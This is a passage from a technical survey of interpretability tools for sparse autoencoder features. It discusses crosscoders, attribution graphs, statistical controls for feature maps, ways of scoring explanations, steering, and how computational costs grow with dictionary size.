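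Those lengths can also give a misleading impression of how many layers a feature depends on. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. They blanked out one layer of the input at a time and measured the relative change in each feature's strength, S_ℓ. They then calculated

`functional coherence = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ`

which runs from 1, if the feature depends on one layer, to 8, if it depends equally on all of them. For example, if blanking one layer changes a feature by 90%, another by 30% and each of the other six by 10%, its coherence is 1.8/0.9, or 2. On Pythia-410M the average was about 2. The same formula applied to the lengths of the decoder vectors gave more than 7.

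The features may span more than two layers despite the gap. Blanking the input tests which layers the crosscoder reads a feature from, while the decoder vectors determine which layers it writes the feature to. If eight neighbouring layers contain much the same information, the crosscoder could read it from one and correctly rebuild all eight.

Demou and colleagues built the weights for all layers from a shared set of components and randomly blanked out 5% of the layer inputs during training so that features could not rely on a single layer. Together, these changes roughly doubled the average coherence. A language model classified 3,319 of the modified crosscoder's 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B as having a shared meaning, such as US states and cities, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. The next table shows how well each type of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B rebuilt the activations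 and how well its features identified categories in six classification tasks.

| Dictionary | Squared error | Average classification score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| Crosscoder with shared components | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Crosscoder with shared components and blanking | 2.07 | 73.0 |

Shared components without blanking gave the best classification score but did not raise coherence on Pythia-410M. Making features depend on more layers therefore doesn't by itself make them more useful. The results come from one training run per variant, and the researchers warn that the judging model sometimes fails to distinguish shared meaning from shared grammar.

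### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features influence which others on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The nodes are the features active on each token, the input tokens and the likely output tokens, along with error nodes that represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

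The researchers hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then linear. For two features on the same token, it is

`effect(s→t) = z_s (d_s · e_t)`

where z_s is the strength of the source feature, d_s is the vector it adds to the residual stream before the target reads it, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. If z_s is 3 and the product of the vectors is 0.4, the source adds 1.2 to the target's input. Attention carries effects between tokens in a similar way.

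The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute size of each effect and scale the effects entering each node so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, multiplying the numbers along a path gives the influence of its first node on its last. Adding up paths of every length gives

`B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I`

Suppose an output token gets 0.6 of its input from feature X, and X gets 0.5 of its input from feature Z. Z then has an influence of 0.3 on the output through X, plus any influence through other paths. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then prune the edges in a similar way. This pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

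The 80% figure refers to influence within the graph, not to the share of the model's computation that the graph keeps. Some of that influence comes from error nodes that nobody can interpret. The graph also can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand. In one example, the model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" after an opening "N". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" form three groups. These feed into groups that promote the letters D, A and G, which together produce the output "DAG". The groupings depend on the researcher's judgement, but researchers can test them by suppressing a group in the model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Neuronpedia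 lets visitors generate attribution graphs for some open models in a browser.

### Resemblance and influence

A link in a similarity graph means two features resemble each other, while an edge in an attribution graph means one affected the other on a particular prompt, and neither relation implies the other. The feature for "Digital" helps activate features that promote the letter D, but it need not resemble them. In a two-dimensional example, a source feature might write in the direction (1, 0), while its target reads from (1, 0) but writes in the direction (0, 1). Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, yet the source directly activates the target.

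Droste and colleagues' results for Pythia-160M suggest that this is common in real models. Correlated activation is not a reliable guide either. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier features in GPT-2, the effect on later features was only weakly related to their correlation with the earlier ones. Two features can be active together because both respond to the same earlier feature.

Similarity graphs cover the whole dictionary, including features that a given prompt doesn't activate, so someone can look up whether a model has a chain of panic features without choosing a prompt. To find out whether those features affect the model's answer to a particular question, they would need an attribution graph for that question, and a different question might produce a different graph.

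## Testing whether a pattern on the map is real

A researcher who finds an interesting cluster on a map should first check that it still appears in a new layout and that random data would not produce a similar one. These checks often need only the decoder vectors, so it makes sense to do them before experimenting on the model. The researcher should then check the explanations of the cluster's features and, last, test whether the features affect the model's output as those explanations predict.

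### Repeating the layout

The quickest check is to run the projection again with different seeds and settings and see which features stay together. A group of 20 features contains 190 pairs. If 170 of the pairs share a cluster in nearly every layout, the group doesn't depend on one particular layout. If only 60 do, the researcher should probably drop the group.

Fixing the seed is no substitute for this, and it may not reproduce a map on another computer. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026), a study of the knotted cords the Inka used as records, grouped the cords with UMAP and HDBSCAN, the combination Bricken and colleagues used for features. With the same settings, one computer produced four clusters and another produced twelve. The likely cause is that UMAP runs parts of its optimisation in parallel.

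A group can also be stable because every layout makes the same error, so the researcher should check it in the original space by computing the cosine similarities between its members' decoder vectors. These similarities measure the group itself, whereas trustworthiness scores the whole map. The right benchmark depends on how the researcher chose the group. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream have an average similarity of 0, but the closest pair among 16,384 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.12. Someone who picks the closest pair in a dictionary of that size should therefore compare its similarity with 0.12.

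### Comparing the map with random data

Researchers rarely have a formula for what chance would produce when the pattern is larger, such as a set of clusters or a branch in a graph. They can instead generate data without the pattern, process it in exactly the same way, and compare the results. The khipu study did this with 20 artificial datasets that had the same averages and correlations as the real measurements. About two-thirds of them produced at least four clusters, so finding four clusters in the real data was not evidence of distinct types of khipu.

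The choice of artificial data matters a great deal. Topaz (2026), in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, examines claims that groups found in a mapper graph are distinct types. Suppose the data form a single long cloud with no gaps, cut in half across the middle. If positions along the cloud follow a bell curve, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. Shuffling the labels "left" and "right" among the points reduces this difference to almost nothing, so the original difference looks highly significant. Topaz proves that, with enough data, this test will always find a difference, whether or not distinct types exist.

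Topaz instead draws points from a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance (the same spread and correlations) as the real data, then builds a new graph from them. Cutting this cloud in half also gives a difference of 1.6, so the real halves differ no more than the artificial ones. Topaz repeated four published analyses, of breast cancer, votes in the US Congress, basketball players and brain tumours. Once he had allowed for outliers, none of them had groups that differed significantly more than those from the artificial data. This doesn't rule out distinct types, and the test can err in either direction if the real data are far from Gaussian. But only one of the 13 mapper analyses he surveyed had compared its graph with any kind of artificial data.

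Shuffling labels is a fair test when the labels come from a separate measurement. Li and colleagues grouped features into lobes by co-occurrence alone, so their method did not guarantee that the lobes would match regions of decoder space. The match could still arise because both depend on another factor, such as how often each feature is active. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) deals with a similar problem by shuffling labels only among pairs of genes with similar co-expression and numbers of neighbours. A researcher could likewise shuffle the lobe labels only among features with similar activation rates.

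A pattern can also be statistically significant but very weak. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* compares the decoder similarity of features in the same co-activation group with the similarity of features in different groups. The averages differ by only 0.075 standard deviations. If both sets of similarities follow a bell curve, they overlap by about 97%. With thousands of features, even a difference this small could be many standard errors from zero, so a researcher should report its size as well as its significance.

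The main controls for a feature map remove different things:

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each coordinate of the decoder vectors across features | the values in each coordinate | how the coordinates vary together |
| Draw random vectors with the same covariance | the overall shape of the cloud | any groups beyond that shape |
| Rewire the neighbour graph | each feature's number of neighbours | which features are neighbours |
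| Train an SAE with random decoder vectors | the model and its activations | learned directions |
| Train an SAE on a randomised model | the text and the architecture | everything the model learned |

### Random directions and untrained models

The last two controls test the dictionary as well as the map. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some, they fixed the decoder vectors at random values and trained only the rest. In others, they fixed the encoder vectors instead. In a third type, called "soft-frozen", the decoder vectors could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

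On average, GPT-4o-mini's explanations correctly predicted whether a passage activated a feature 90% of the time for the ordinary features and 87% or 88% of the time for the soft-frozen ones. Soft-frozen features can still learn a good deal, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that readable features need hardly any learning. A similarity of 0.8 lets a vector turn by 37° from its starting point, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it. Random directions almost never come that close.

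The fully random versions are a stricter control, and they did worse. At one setting, an ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance, a soft-frozen one explained 79%, and those with a fixed decoder or encoder explained about 60%. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the features had explanations that were right more than 70% of the time.

The fixed decoders did match ordinary SAEs on one test relevant to concept searches. For each concept, such as a language or a news topic, the researchers chose the single feature that best separated examples of it from other text. At one setting, features chosen this way classified new examples with an accuracy of 0.70 in both types of dictionary, where guessing would give 0.50. A dictionary has so many features that a few will fit almost any concept, so finding one that matches "plant" is weak evidence that the dictionary has captured how the model represents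 plants.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the randomised models. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the explanation scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In small models, the randomised versions scored worse, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

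A randomised network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn features for single words, and these are easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. They also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on eight has 3 bits. Entropy stayed low in the randomised models but rose with depth in the trained ones, which suggests that the trained models' later features were more abstract.

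This is a particular problem for maps that place features by their explanations. Suppose an untrained model has one feature for "Paris" and another for "London". The explanations would name the two words, and the embedding model would place them close together because it has learned that both are cities. The map could then have a cluster of cities even though the model under study has learned nothing about them. A researcher can check for this by making a second map from a randomised copy of the model and discounting any clusters that appear on both.

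### Scoring the explanations

Heap and colleagues describe three ways to score an explanation. In simulation, a language model reads the explanation and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. This method takes a lot of computation. Detection is the passage-sorting test that McDougall and colleagues use. In fuzzing, the language model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A vague explanation such as "gardening" might do well in detection, because the topic of a passage is a good clue, but badly in fuzzing.

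Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote each explanation from up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly. A second copy then sorted 100 passages: 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that did not. The 90% for ordinary features is a good score on this test, but it can make an explanation seem more precise than it is, because half of the test passages activate the feature, a far larger share than in ordinary text.

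Suppose a feature is active in 1% of passages, and its explanation matches 82% of these but also 2% of the others. The explanation would score 90% on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In 10,000 ordinary passages, it would match 82 of the 100 where the feature is active and 198 where it isn't, so about seven in ten matches would be wrong.

Critics also object that explanations based on the strongest examples misdescribe a feature's weaker activity, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weaker responses to other monuments. An average score can hide this failure. An explanation that correctly sorts all 50 inactive passages and all 25 that activate the feature strongly, but only 15 of the 25 that activate it weakly, still scores 90%. Reporting separate scores for strong and weak activity would reveal the failure with little extra work.

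Testing explanations on random text avoids favouring the passages that activate a feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its features this way, but warns that small random samples will probably underestimate how good the explanations are. A feature active on one token in 1,000 would be active in only about 6% of 64-token fragments, so most of the sample provides little information about it. Sampling passages from each level of activity, as Korznikov and colleagues did for half of their test, is a better compromise.

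### ConceptViz's matrix

In ConceptViz, Li, Wen and colleagues plot sample passages on a matrix to show where an explanation goes wrong, which a single score can't do. The matrix ranks passages vertically by their strongest activation and horizontally by their similarity to the explanation, as measured by an embedding model. If the explanation is good, the passages lie roughly along the diagonal, with the most similar and most strongly activating at the top right.

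A passage at the top left of the matrix activates the feature strongly but doesn't fit the explanation, which suggests that the explanation is missing something. If a passage at the bottom right fits the explanation but hardly activates the feature, the explanation may be too broad. Because ConceptViz samples passages at all levels of activation, users can also see in the matrix where an explanation is wrong about weaker activations.

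For the "plant" feature, the passage about a factory was at the top left. The user concluded that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant" but also links it with vegetation. A new explanation could easily include both senses. For "superhero", the user checked feature 12945, which was active on the names of superheroes. The passages that activated it most strongly covered many unrelated subjects, so the user dismissed it.

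Points off the diagonal need checking before anyone rewrites the explanation, because the embedding model compares the explanation with a whole 128-token passage, while the feature may respond to only one token. A news story about a burglary that mentions a broken plant pot would rank low for similarity to "plants", although the explanation correctly predicts the activation. A feature for a single word could produce many such points.

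### Steering as a test

Even a perfect explanation of when a feature is active doesn't establish what the feature does. Steering can test this. With a decoder vector d, it changes the model's activation a to

`a' = a + αd`

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If the feature has a strength of 3 on a token, setting α to −3 cancels its contribution there. On a token where the feature is inactive, the same setting pushes the activation in the opposite direction, which the model may never do on its own.

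If strengthening the "plant" feature leads to more text about plants, the result supports the explanation, because a wrong explanation would probably have predicted something else. It doesn't rule out other explanations, though. Adding almost any large enough vector to the model's activations will change the output, so the researcher should also try random vectors of the same length. ConceptViz's user steered the model from a sentence about a beautiful garden, where more vegetation is likely even if the feature only promotes the word "plant". A sentence about a car company would be a better test. If the model started writing about leaves, the feature would seem to represent vegetation. If it wrote about assembly lines, the feature would seem to represent the word "plant", which can also mean a factory.

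Steering also tests only how the decoder vector affects later layers, not what activates the feature, which depends on the encoder. For example, a feature could respond to both factories and gardens but push the output only towards gardens.

Korznikov and colleagues used a test called RAVEL to measure how well editing works without learned directions. In this test, a researcher copies some feature strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 over a range of settings. SAEs with fixed random decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, and soft-frozen ones reached 0.78.

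In this test, a program learns which feature strengths to copy, and it can combine as many of the 73,728 features as it needs. Success shows that some combination of features carries information about countries, but it doesn't show that the explanation of any one feature is right. Steering a single feature tests its explanation more directly, but a researcher who tries many features, strengths and prompts will eventually get a convincing example. A participant in ConceptViz's user study said that finding anything meaningful sometimes took several attempts. Such examples would be more persuasive if the researcher chose the prompts and wrote down the expected result beforehand.

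### Explainable Mapper

These checks take time, and a mapper graph can have hundreds of nodes. *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain parts of the graph and test the explanations. Its points are the vectors that models such as BERT compute for words in context, rather than SAE features. For example, two points might be the word "since" in two different sentences.

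The system has an Explanation Agent and a Verification Agent, both of which are sets of fixed prompts for GPT-4o rather than programs that plan for themselves. They use three operations:

- Summarising describes what the words in one part of the graph have in common, or how usage changes along an edge or a path.
- Comparing describes how two parts of the same kind, such as two nodes, are alike and how they differ.
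- Perturbing makes a small change to a sentence while keeping the word under study.

To verify the explanation of a node, the system creates five variations of each sentence by replacing one word or rephrasing it. It computes the new vector of the word under study and keeps the variation if this vector is still close enough to the others in the node. GPT-4o then explains the node again from the varied sentences, and an embedding model measures the similarity between the two explanations to give a consistency score. The system checks edges and paths the same way.

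In one example from a version of BERT trained to classify prepositions, the two meanings of "since" are mixed in layer 1. By layer 6 they lie along a path, with the causal meaning ("since you ask") at one end and the temporal meaning ("since Monday") at the other. By layer 12 they are in separate pieces of the graph. The explanation of the path had a consistency score of 0.8.

The researchers stress that the score measures whether an explanation is stable, not whether it is right. A vague explanation can easily score high because it fits almost any sentence. One expert who tried the system wanted to know what a good score looks like. The scores between explanations of unrelated nodes would be a useful baseline for this.

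The path explanations may also describe progressions that don't exist. In their published prompt, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues present the nodes as a sequence over time and ask GPT-4o how word usage "evolves" along it. A language model will probably describe some progression in any list if asked for one. The researchers could test this by shuffling the nodes and checking whether GPT-4o still describes a smooth change.

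Six experts in language and machine learning then tried the system. All worked with word vectors, but none had used mapper before. The researchers identified 26 cases in which an expert used the agents to interpret part of a graph. The experts accepted the explanation in 19 cases, rejected it in 3, were undecided in 2 and gave no verdict in 2.

In the researchers' table of cases, experts who had already formed a specific idea of their own accepted four of seven explanations, while those who had only a general idea or none accepted 15 of 19. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but they raise the possibility that people accept a plausible explanation more readily when they have nothing to compare it with.

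One of the rejected explanations had a consistency score of 0.92. In it, one group of sentences about resources concerned "abundance or lack" and another concerned "scarcity". The expert pointed out that these are nearly the same. He had thought the groups were about island countries and mainland countries, but when he checked the sentences again, he found islands in both groups and began to doubt his own idea. In another case, an expert couldn't decide whether the explanation of a long path was right, because checking it meant opening every node.

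The method would need some changes to work on SAE features. The system could vary a passage and check whether the feature stays active. For the "plant" feature, replacing "plant" with "factory" would show whether the feature responds to the word or to the idea of a factory. Most of the dictionaries researchers map come from models like Gemma, in which a token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it. The variations would therefore have to be made at or before the token, since later changes would have no effect.

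### Do the tools help people?

The evidence from users is mostly about whether they like the tools. After their guided and open tasks, the 12 students in the ConceptViz study rated ten statements about the system. The lowest average was 4.33 out of 5, for "It is easy to learn the system", and the highest was 4.67, for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again. All ten statements were worded favourably and the students were rating the system for the people who had built it, both of which may have encouraged agreement.

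The study did not include a comparison tool, so the ratings can't show whether the students found better features, or found them faster, than with Neuronpedia's text search. The study of Explainable Mapper has the same limitation. One expert said reading a summary was "way quicker" than drawing conclusions from the sentences, but the researchers did not time the two methods or check the conclusions against a known answer.

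A controlled study could give two groups the same dictionary and ask them to find the features for a concept, using a concept whose features the researchers had already identified by testing the model. One group would use a map and the other a text search, and the researchers would compare how many of the features each group found, how many wrong ones it accepted and how long it took. Open exploration has no known correct answers, so there the researchers could give some participants a map from a randomised model without telling them. If those participants reported as many discoveries as people using the real map, and were as confident in them, the map would be encouraging people to see patterns that the model had never learned.

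## How cost grows with features, layers and concepts

Many of the tools described so far were tried on dictionaries of 16,000 to 65,000 features, but the largest dictionaries have hundreds of times as many. Doubling the number of features doubles the time some stages of making a map take, and quadruples the time it takes to compare every feature with every other. That comparison is therefore usually the first calculation to become impossible.

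| Stage | Cost grows with | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting examples | amount of text × features | text that resembles the SAE's training data |
| Writing explanations | features | a cheaper language model |
| Scoring explanations | features × test passages | a small embedding model |
| Embedding explanations | features | shorter vectors |
| Finding neighbours | features squared | approximate search |
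| Projecting | features × neighbours of each | a graphics card |
| Building a ball mapper graph | features × balls | selecting features first |
| Searching for concepts | features × concepts | storing only the close matches |
| Drawing | features on screen | several levels of detail |

### Collecting examples

If each token activates 50 features, 10 million tokens produce 500 million activations. That is an average of about 30,500 per feature in a dictionary of 16,384 features, but only 500 in a dictionary of one million and 15 in one of 34 million. To keep that average the same, the amount of text has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

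Rare features run short of examples well before the average feature does. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) collected activations from Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens, in passages of 256 tokens. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were active no more than 200 times and 15% were never active. In a dictionary of about 16,000, about 10% were active fewer than 200 times.

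The share of features that were never active also fell, from 15% to 1%, when the group switched to a collection closer to the SAE's training data. Using passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, reduced it to 5%. The type of text and the passage length are therefore worth checking before paying to process ten times as much text.

One run of the model supplies the activations for every layer, but each layer needs its own SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, computing the strengths of 65,536 features from an activation of 2,304 numbers takes about 151 million multiplications per token. Doing this for all 26 layers takes 3.9 billion, more than the roughly 2.6 billion needed to run the model itself.

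Storing every activation takes 6 GB per layer, or 156 GB for 26 layers, if each layer has 500 million activations and each activation uses 4 bytes each for the feature's number, the token's position and the strength. Most tools need only a few dozen examples per feature. Storing 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, at 4 bytes a token, takes about 9 GB for all 26 layers.

### Writing and scoring explanations

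In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that its method could explain and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, put the cost of writing explanations with Llama 3.1 70B at $200 per million features. At that price, explanations would cost about $340 for the 1.7 million features in 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and $2,400 for the 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

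Time can be more of a problem than money. EleutherAI measured about 3.1 seconds per explanation on one graphics card. At that rate, a million features would take about 36 days. But the explanations are independent, so 100 cards could generate them in about nine hours.

Scoring an explanation properly takes much longer than writing it. In EleutherAI's detection test, a language model sorts passages five at a time, taking 4.3 seconds per round. The full test has 70 passages, so it takes 14 rounds, or about a minute per feature. The $8,500 estimate seems to cover only one round per feature. At the prices EleutherAI lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing 1.5 million explanations and scoring each on five passages would cost $8,910. Scoring each on all 70 would raise the total to about $58,000.

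Detection still uses far fewer prompt tokens than simulation, which needs about 33 times as many for the same five passages. Using a small embedding model is even faster. It measures how similar the explanation is to passages that activate the feature and to passages that don't, and a good explanation should be closer to the first set. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

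Labelling some features doesn't require a language model. EleutherAI looked for features whose strongest activations involve 20 or fewer different tokens, then put those tokens into scrambled sentences to check whether the features were still active. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed this test. A researcher could label these features with the tokens themselves.

Low prices depend on short examples. Paulo and colleagues give the explaining model 32-token passages and expect it to do badly on features that are active over longer stretches of text. Longer passages would require either fewer examples or a more powerful, more expensive model.

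Embedding the explanations adds little computation, because each explanation has about 30 tokens, compared with the roughly 960 that the language model reads to write it. ConceptViz uses a vector of 3,072 numbers for each explanation, so the vectors for a million explanations take up 12.3 GB at 4 bytes per number.

### The pairwise problem

A dictionary of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Storing one distance for each pair, at 4 bytes a distance, therefore takes

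`4 × n(n − 1)/2 = 2n(n − 1) bytes`

A neighbour list needs far less space. Storing a number and a distance for each of the 15 nearest neighbours takes 120 bytes per feature.

| Features | Pairs | Space for all distances | Space for 15 neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 134 million | 0.54 GB | 2 MB |
| 65,536 | 2.1 billion | 8.6 GB | 8 MB |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 2 TB | 120 MB |
| 34 million | 578 trillion | 2.3 PB | 4.1 GB |

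UMAP needs only the neighbour lists, so a program can discard the other distances as it goes. This solves the storage problem, but an exact search still has to calculate every distance.

### Approximate neighbour search

Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of these calculations. One widely used method, NN-Descent, works because a neighbour of a neighbour is often a neighbour too. It starts with a random list of neighbours for each feature. It then compares each feature with its neighbours' neighbours, keeps the closest, and repeats until the lists hardly change. With 15 neighbours per feature, a simple version makes at most 15 × 15 = 225 comparisons per feature in each round. Ten rounds take at most 2,250 comparisons per feature, while an exact search of a million features takes almost a million.

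Chen and colleagues tested ibUMAP on 3 million word vectors of 300 numbers each, which resemble a large feature dictionary more closely than most of their other datasets do. On one graphics card, building the neighbour network took 27 seconds with approximate search and 1,638 seconds with exact search. Arranging the dots on the plane then took about 3 seconds.

This faster search misses some neighbours. If it finds each true neighbour independently with a probability of 95%, only about 46% of features will have all 15 neighbours correct. This has little effect on most regions of a map, but a missing link could separate two groups that are connected by only a few links.

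SAE features may also be harder to search than word vectors. Suppose feature B has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with both A and C, and A and C are otherwise unrelated. The similarity between A and C is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so looking at B's neighbours is a good way to find C from A. If both similarities are only 0.2, A and C have a similarity of 0.04, little more than two random directions might have. The search is therefore more likely to miss the neighbours of isolated features, and isolated features matter most to someone looking for unusual ones.

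A researcher can estimate what share of neighbours the search misses by finding the exact neighbours of 1,000 random features. In a dictionary of a million features, this takes a billion comparisons, or 0.2% of the number needed to compare all the pairs.

Approximate search on a graphics card can also return different neighbours each time, so Chen and colleagues' software, ibUMAP, switches to exact search when the user fixes the random seed. On the six datasets with at least a million points, fixing the seed typically made ibUMAP about 12 times slower and cuML, Nvidia's version of UMAP, about nine times slower. Even with the seed fixed, one of cuML's five runs on the word vectors differed from the others.

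Exact search may be practical for a single dictionary of moderate size. If the time is proportional to the number of pairs and the length of the vectors, Chen and colleagues' result implies that exact search would take about 6 seconds for 65,536 decoder vectors of 2,304 numbers each, and 23 minutes for a million. By the same estimate, 34 million would take 19 days, even if the card had enough memory.

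### Projection times

On graphics cards, finding each point's neighbours takes far longer than laying out the points. In Chen and colleagues' tests on datasets of at least 100,000 points, building the neighbour network typically took 80% of ibUMAP's total time, and the layout took 8%. A faster layout method therefore saves little time on a large map unless the neighbour search also becomes faster.

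A map of one ordinary dictionary is quick to make even without a graphics card. On an eight-core desktop processor, standard UMAP took 15 seconds to project 56,962 cells with 62 measurements each. Fixing the random seed raised this to 49 seconds, because the software then uses only one core. ibUMAP took about 7 seconds with or without a fixed seed. Decoder vectors have many more than 62 entries, so the neighbour search would take longer.

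Memory is a more serious limit. The desktop had 32 GB, and Chen and colleagues did not run the programs that work without a graphics card on five of their large datasets, because those programs were known to run out of memory. One of these datasets has a million points with 960 numbers each. A million decoder vectors from Gemma 2 2B would need more than twice as much space. The same programs could handle 1.1 million cells with 50 numbers each, so the length of the vectors matters as well as their number.

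Biologists often reduce the number of dimensions in their data before projecting it, but this may work badly for decoder vectors. If the features were spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, the best 50 would keep only about 2% of the variance. Storing each number in 2 bytes instead of 4 is safer because it halves the space without discarding dimensions.

Methods that preserve density take longer. Poorna and Cicerone report that ScaleMAP takes roughly twice as long as UMAP, partly because they run it for 800 rounds instead of 200.

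Li, Wen and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 16,384 features per layer. They identify UMAP as the step that needs the most computation as dictionaries grow to hundreds of thousands of features, and suggest spreading the projection over several machines. Users don't have to wait for the projection, because the system calculates the positions in advance. They report that searches and drawing stayed responsive with up to a million features, but give no response times.

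Clustering could become a problem for ConceptViz before UMAP does. Common implementations of Ward's method store the distance between every pair of points, which would take at least 2 TB for a million features. Merging only groups that are linked in the neighbour network would avoid this but could change the resulting groups.

### Ball mapper and selected features

SAE Semantic Explorer computes ball mapper's default radius from the distances between all pairs of displayed features, so the pairwise problem can arise before ball mapper builds any balls. A list of concepts that selects 5,000 features from a layer gives 12.5 million distances, which take up 50 MB. The distances would take up 8.6 GB for all 65,536 features in the layer, and 5.8 TB for a single graph of all 26 layers. The default is therefore practical only because Yan and colleagues select features by concept first.

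A random sample of pairs would be enough for a rough estimate of the radius. A million sampled distances take only 4 MB, whatever the size of the dictionary. But if each of 65,536 features has 15 near neighbours, fewer than 0.05% of all pairs are close, so a sample of a million would contain fewer than 500 of them. An estimate of a small radius would therefore be less reliable than one of a large radius.

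Building the graph can also be slow, because the program may have to compare each feature with the centre of every ball. With SAE Semantic Explorer's default limit of five features per node, 65,536 features would need at least 13,108 balls and up to 859 million comparisons. The program might have to repeat many of these comparisons each time it shrinks the radius.

### More layers

For 65,536 features in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, the decoder vectors take up

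`65,536 × 26 × 2,304 × 4 bytes = 15.7 GB`

This fits in the memory of a good desktop, but larger collections don't. The 256 dictionaries that He and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B contain about 21 million features. Their decoder vectors have 4,096 numbers each and take up 172 GB even at 2 bytes per number, about ten times as much as the model itself. A tool can load one layer at a time, as ConceptViz and SAE Semantic Explorer do, but then the user can't see several layers together.

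The number of comparisons needed to follow features through the model depends on which layers the researcher compares. Comparing each of Gemma 2 2B's layers with the next takes 25 sets of 4.3 billion comparisons, or 107 billion. At the speed of Chen and colleagues' exact search, this would take about two and a half minutes. Comparing every layer with every other takes 325 sets, which would take about half an hour. The results take up little space if the program keeps only the best match for each feature.

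Putting all 26 layers on one map is more demanding because the map has 26 times as many features as a map of one layer, and 676 times as many pairs of features.

### More concepts

Comparing the 1,448 concepts in Yan and colleagues' version of THINGSplus with all 1.7 million features takes about 2.5 billion comparisons. Doubling the number of either concepts or features doubles the number of comparisons. With explanation embeddings of 3,072 numbers, this would take about five seconds at the speed of Chen and colleagues' search.

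Network requests may take much longer than the arithmetic. If SAE Semantic Explorer has to send Neuronpedia a separate request for each concept in each layer, it will need 37,648 requests, which would take more than ten hours at one per second. The tool needs to do this only once if it stores the results. Storing every similarity would take about 10 GB, but storing only those above, say, 0.4 would take far less and still let the user change the threshold.

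Checking the results takes the longest. The calculation takes a few seconds, but reading one matching feature for every concept in every layer would take about 314 hours, at 30 seconds for each of the 37,648 features.

### The screen and the reader

A 1920 × 1080 screen has about 2.07 million pixels, so a map of 34 million features that filled the screen would have about 16 features per pixel. A faster computer can't help, because even a perfect projection would have to draw features on top of one another.

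Dots must be larger than one pixel for people to see and click them. About 230,000 3×3-pixel dots would fill the screen, but UMAP groups dots into clusters, so many would overlap with far fewer dots. Density shading and levels of detail let a tool draw fewer items, but they hide most features until the reader zooms in.

Labels fill the screen even sooner. A label of 100 by 20 pixels covers 2,000 pixels, so about 1,000 labels would cover the whole screen. If labels take up a tenth of the screen, about 100 fit, which is fewer than 1% of the features in a dictionary of 16,384.

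Sending the map to a browser is less of a problem. At 12 bytes for each dot's position and colour, a million dots take up 12 MB and 34 million take up about 400 MB. The explanations, at about 120 characters each, would take up roughly ten times as much, so the tool should fetch each one only when the reader selects its feature.

The limit that matters first therefore depends on the size of the dictionary:

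| Features | Machine | Screen | What gives out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | all distances fit in memory | room to label under 1% of features | the reader |
| 65,536 | all distances may fill a laptop's memory | dots would cover 28% of the screen without overlap | the reader, unless the tool stores all distances |
| 1 million | UMAP may need a graphics card | one feature for every two pixels | memory |
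| 34 million | decoder vectors of 2,304 numbers take up 313 GB | 16 features per pixel | memory |

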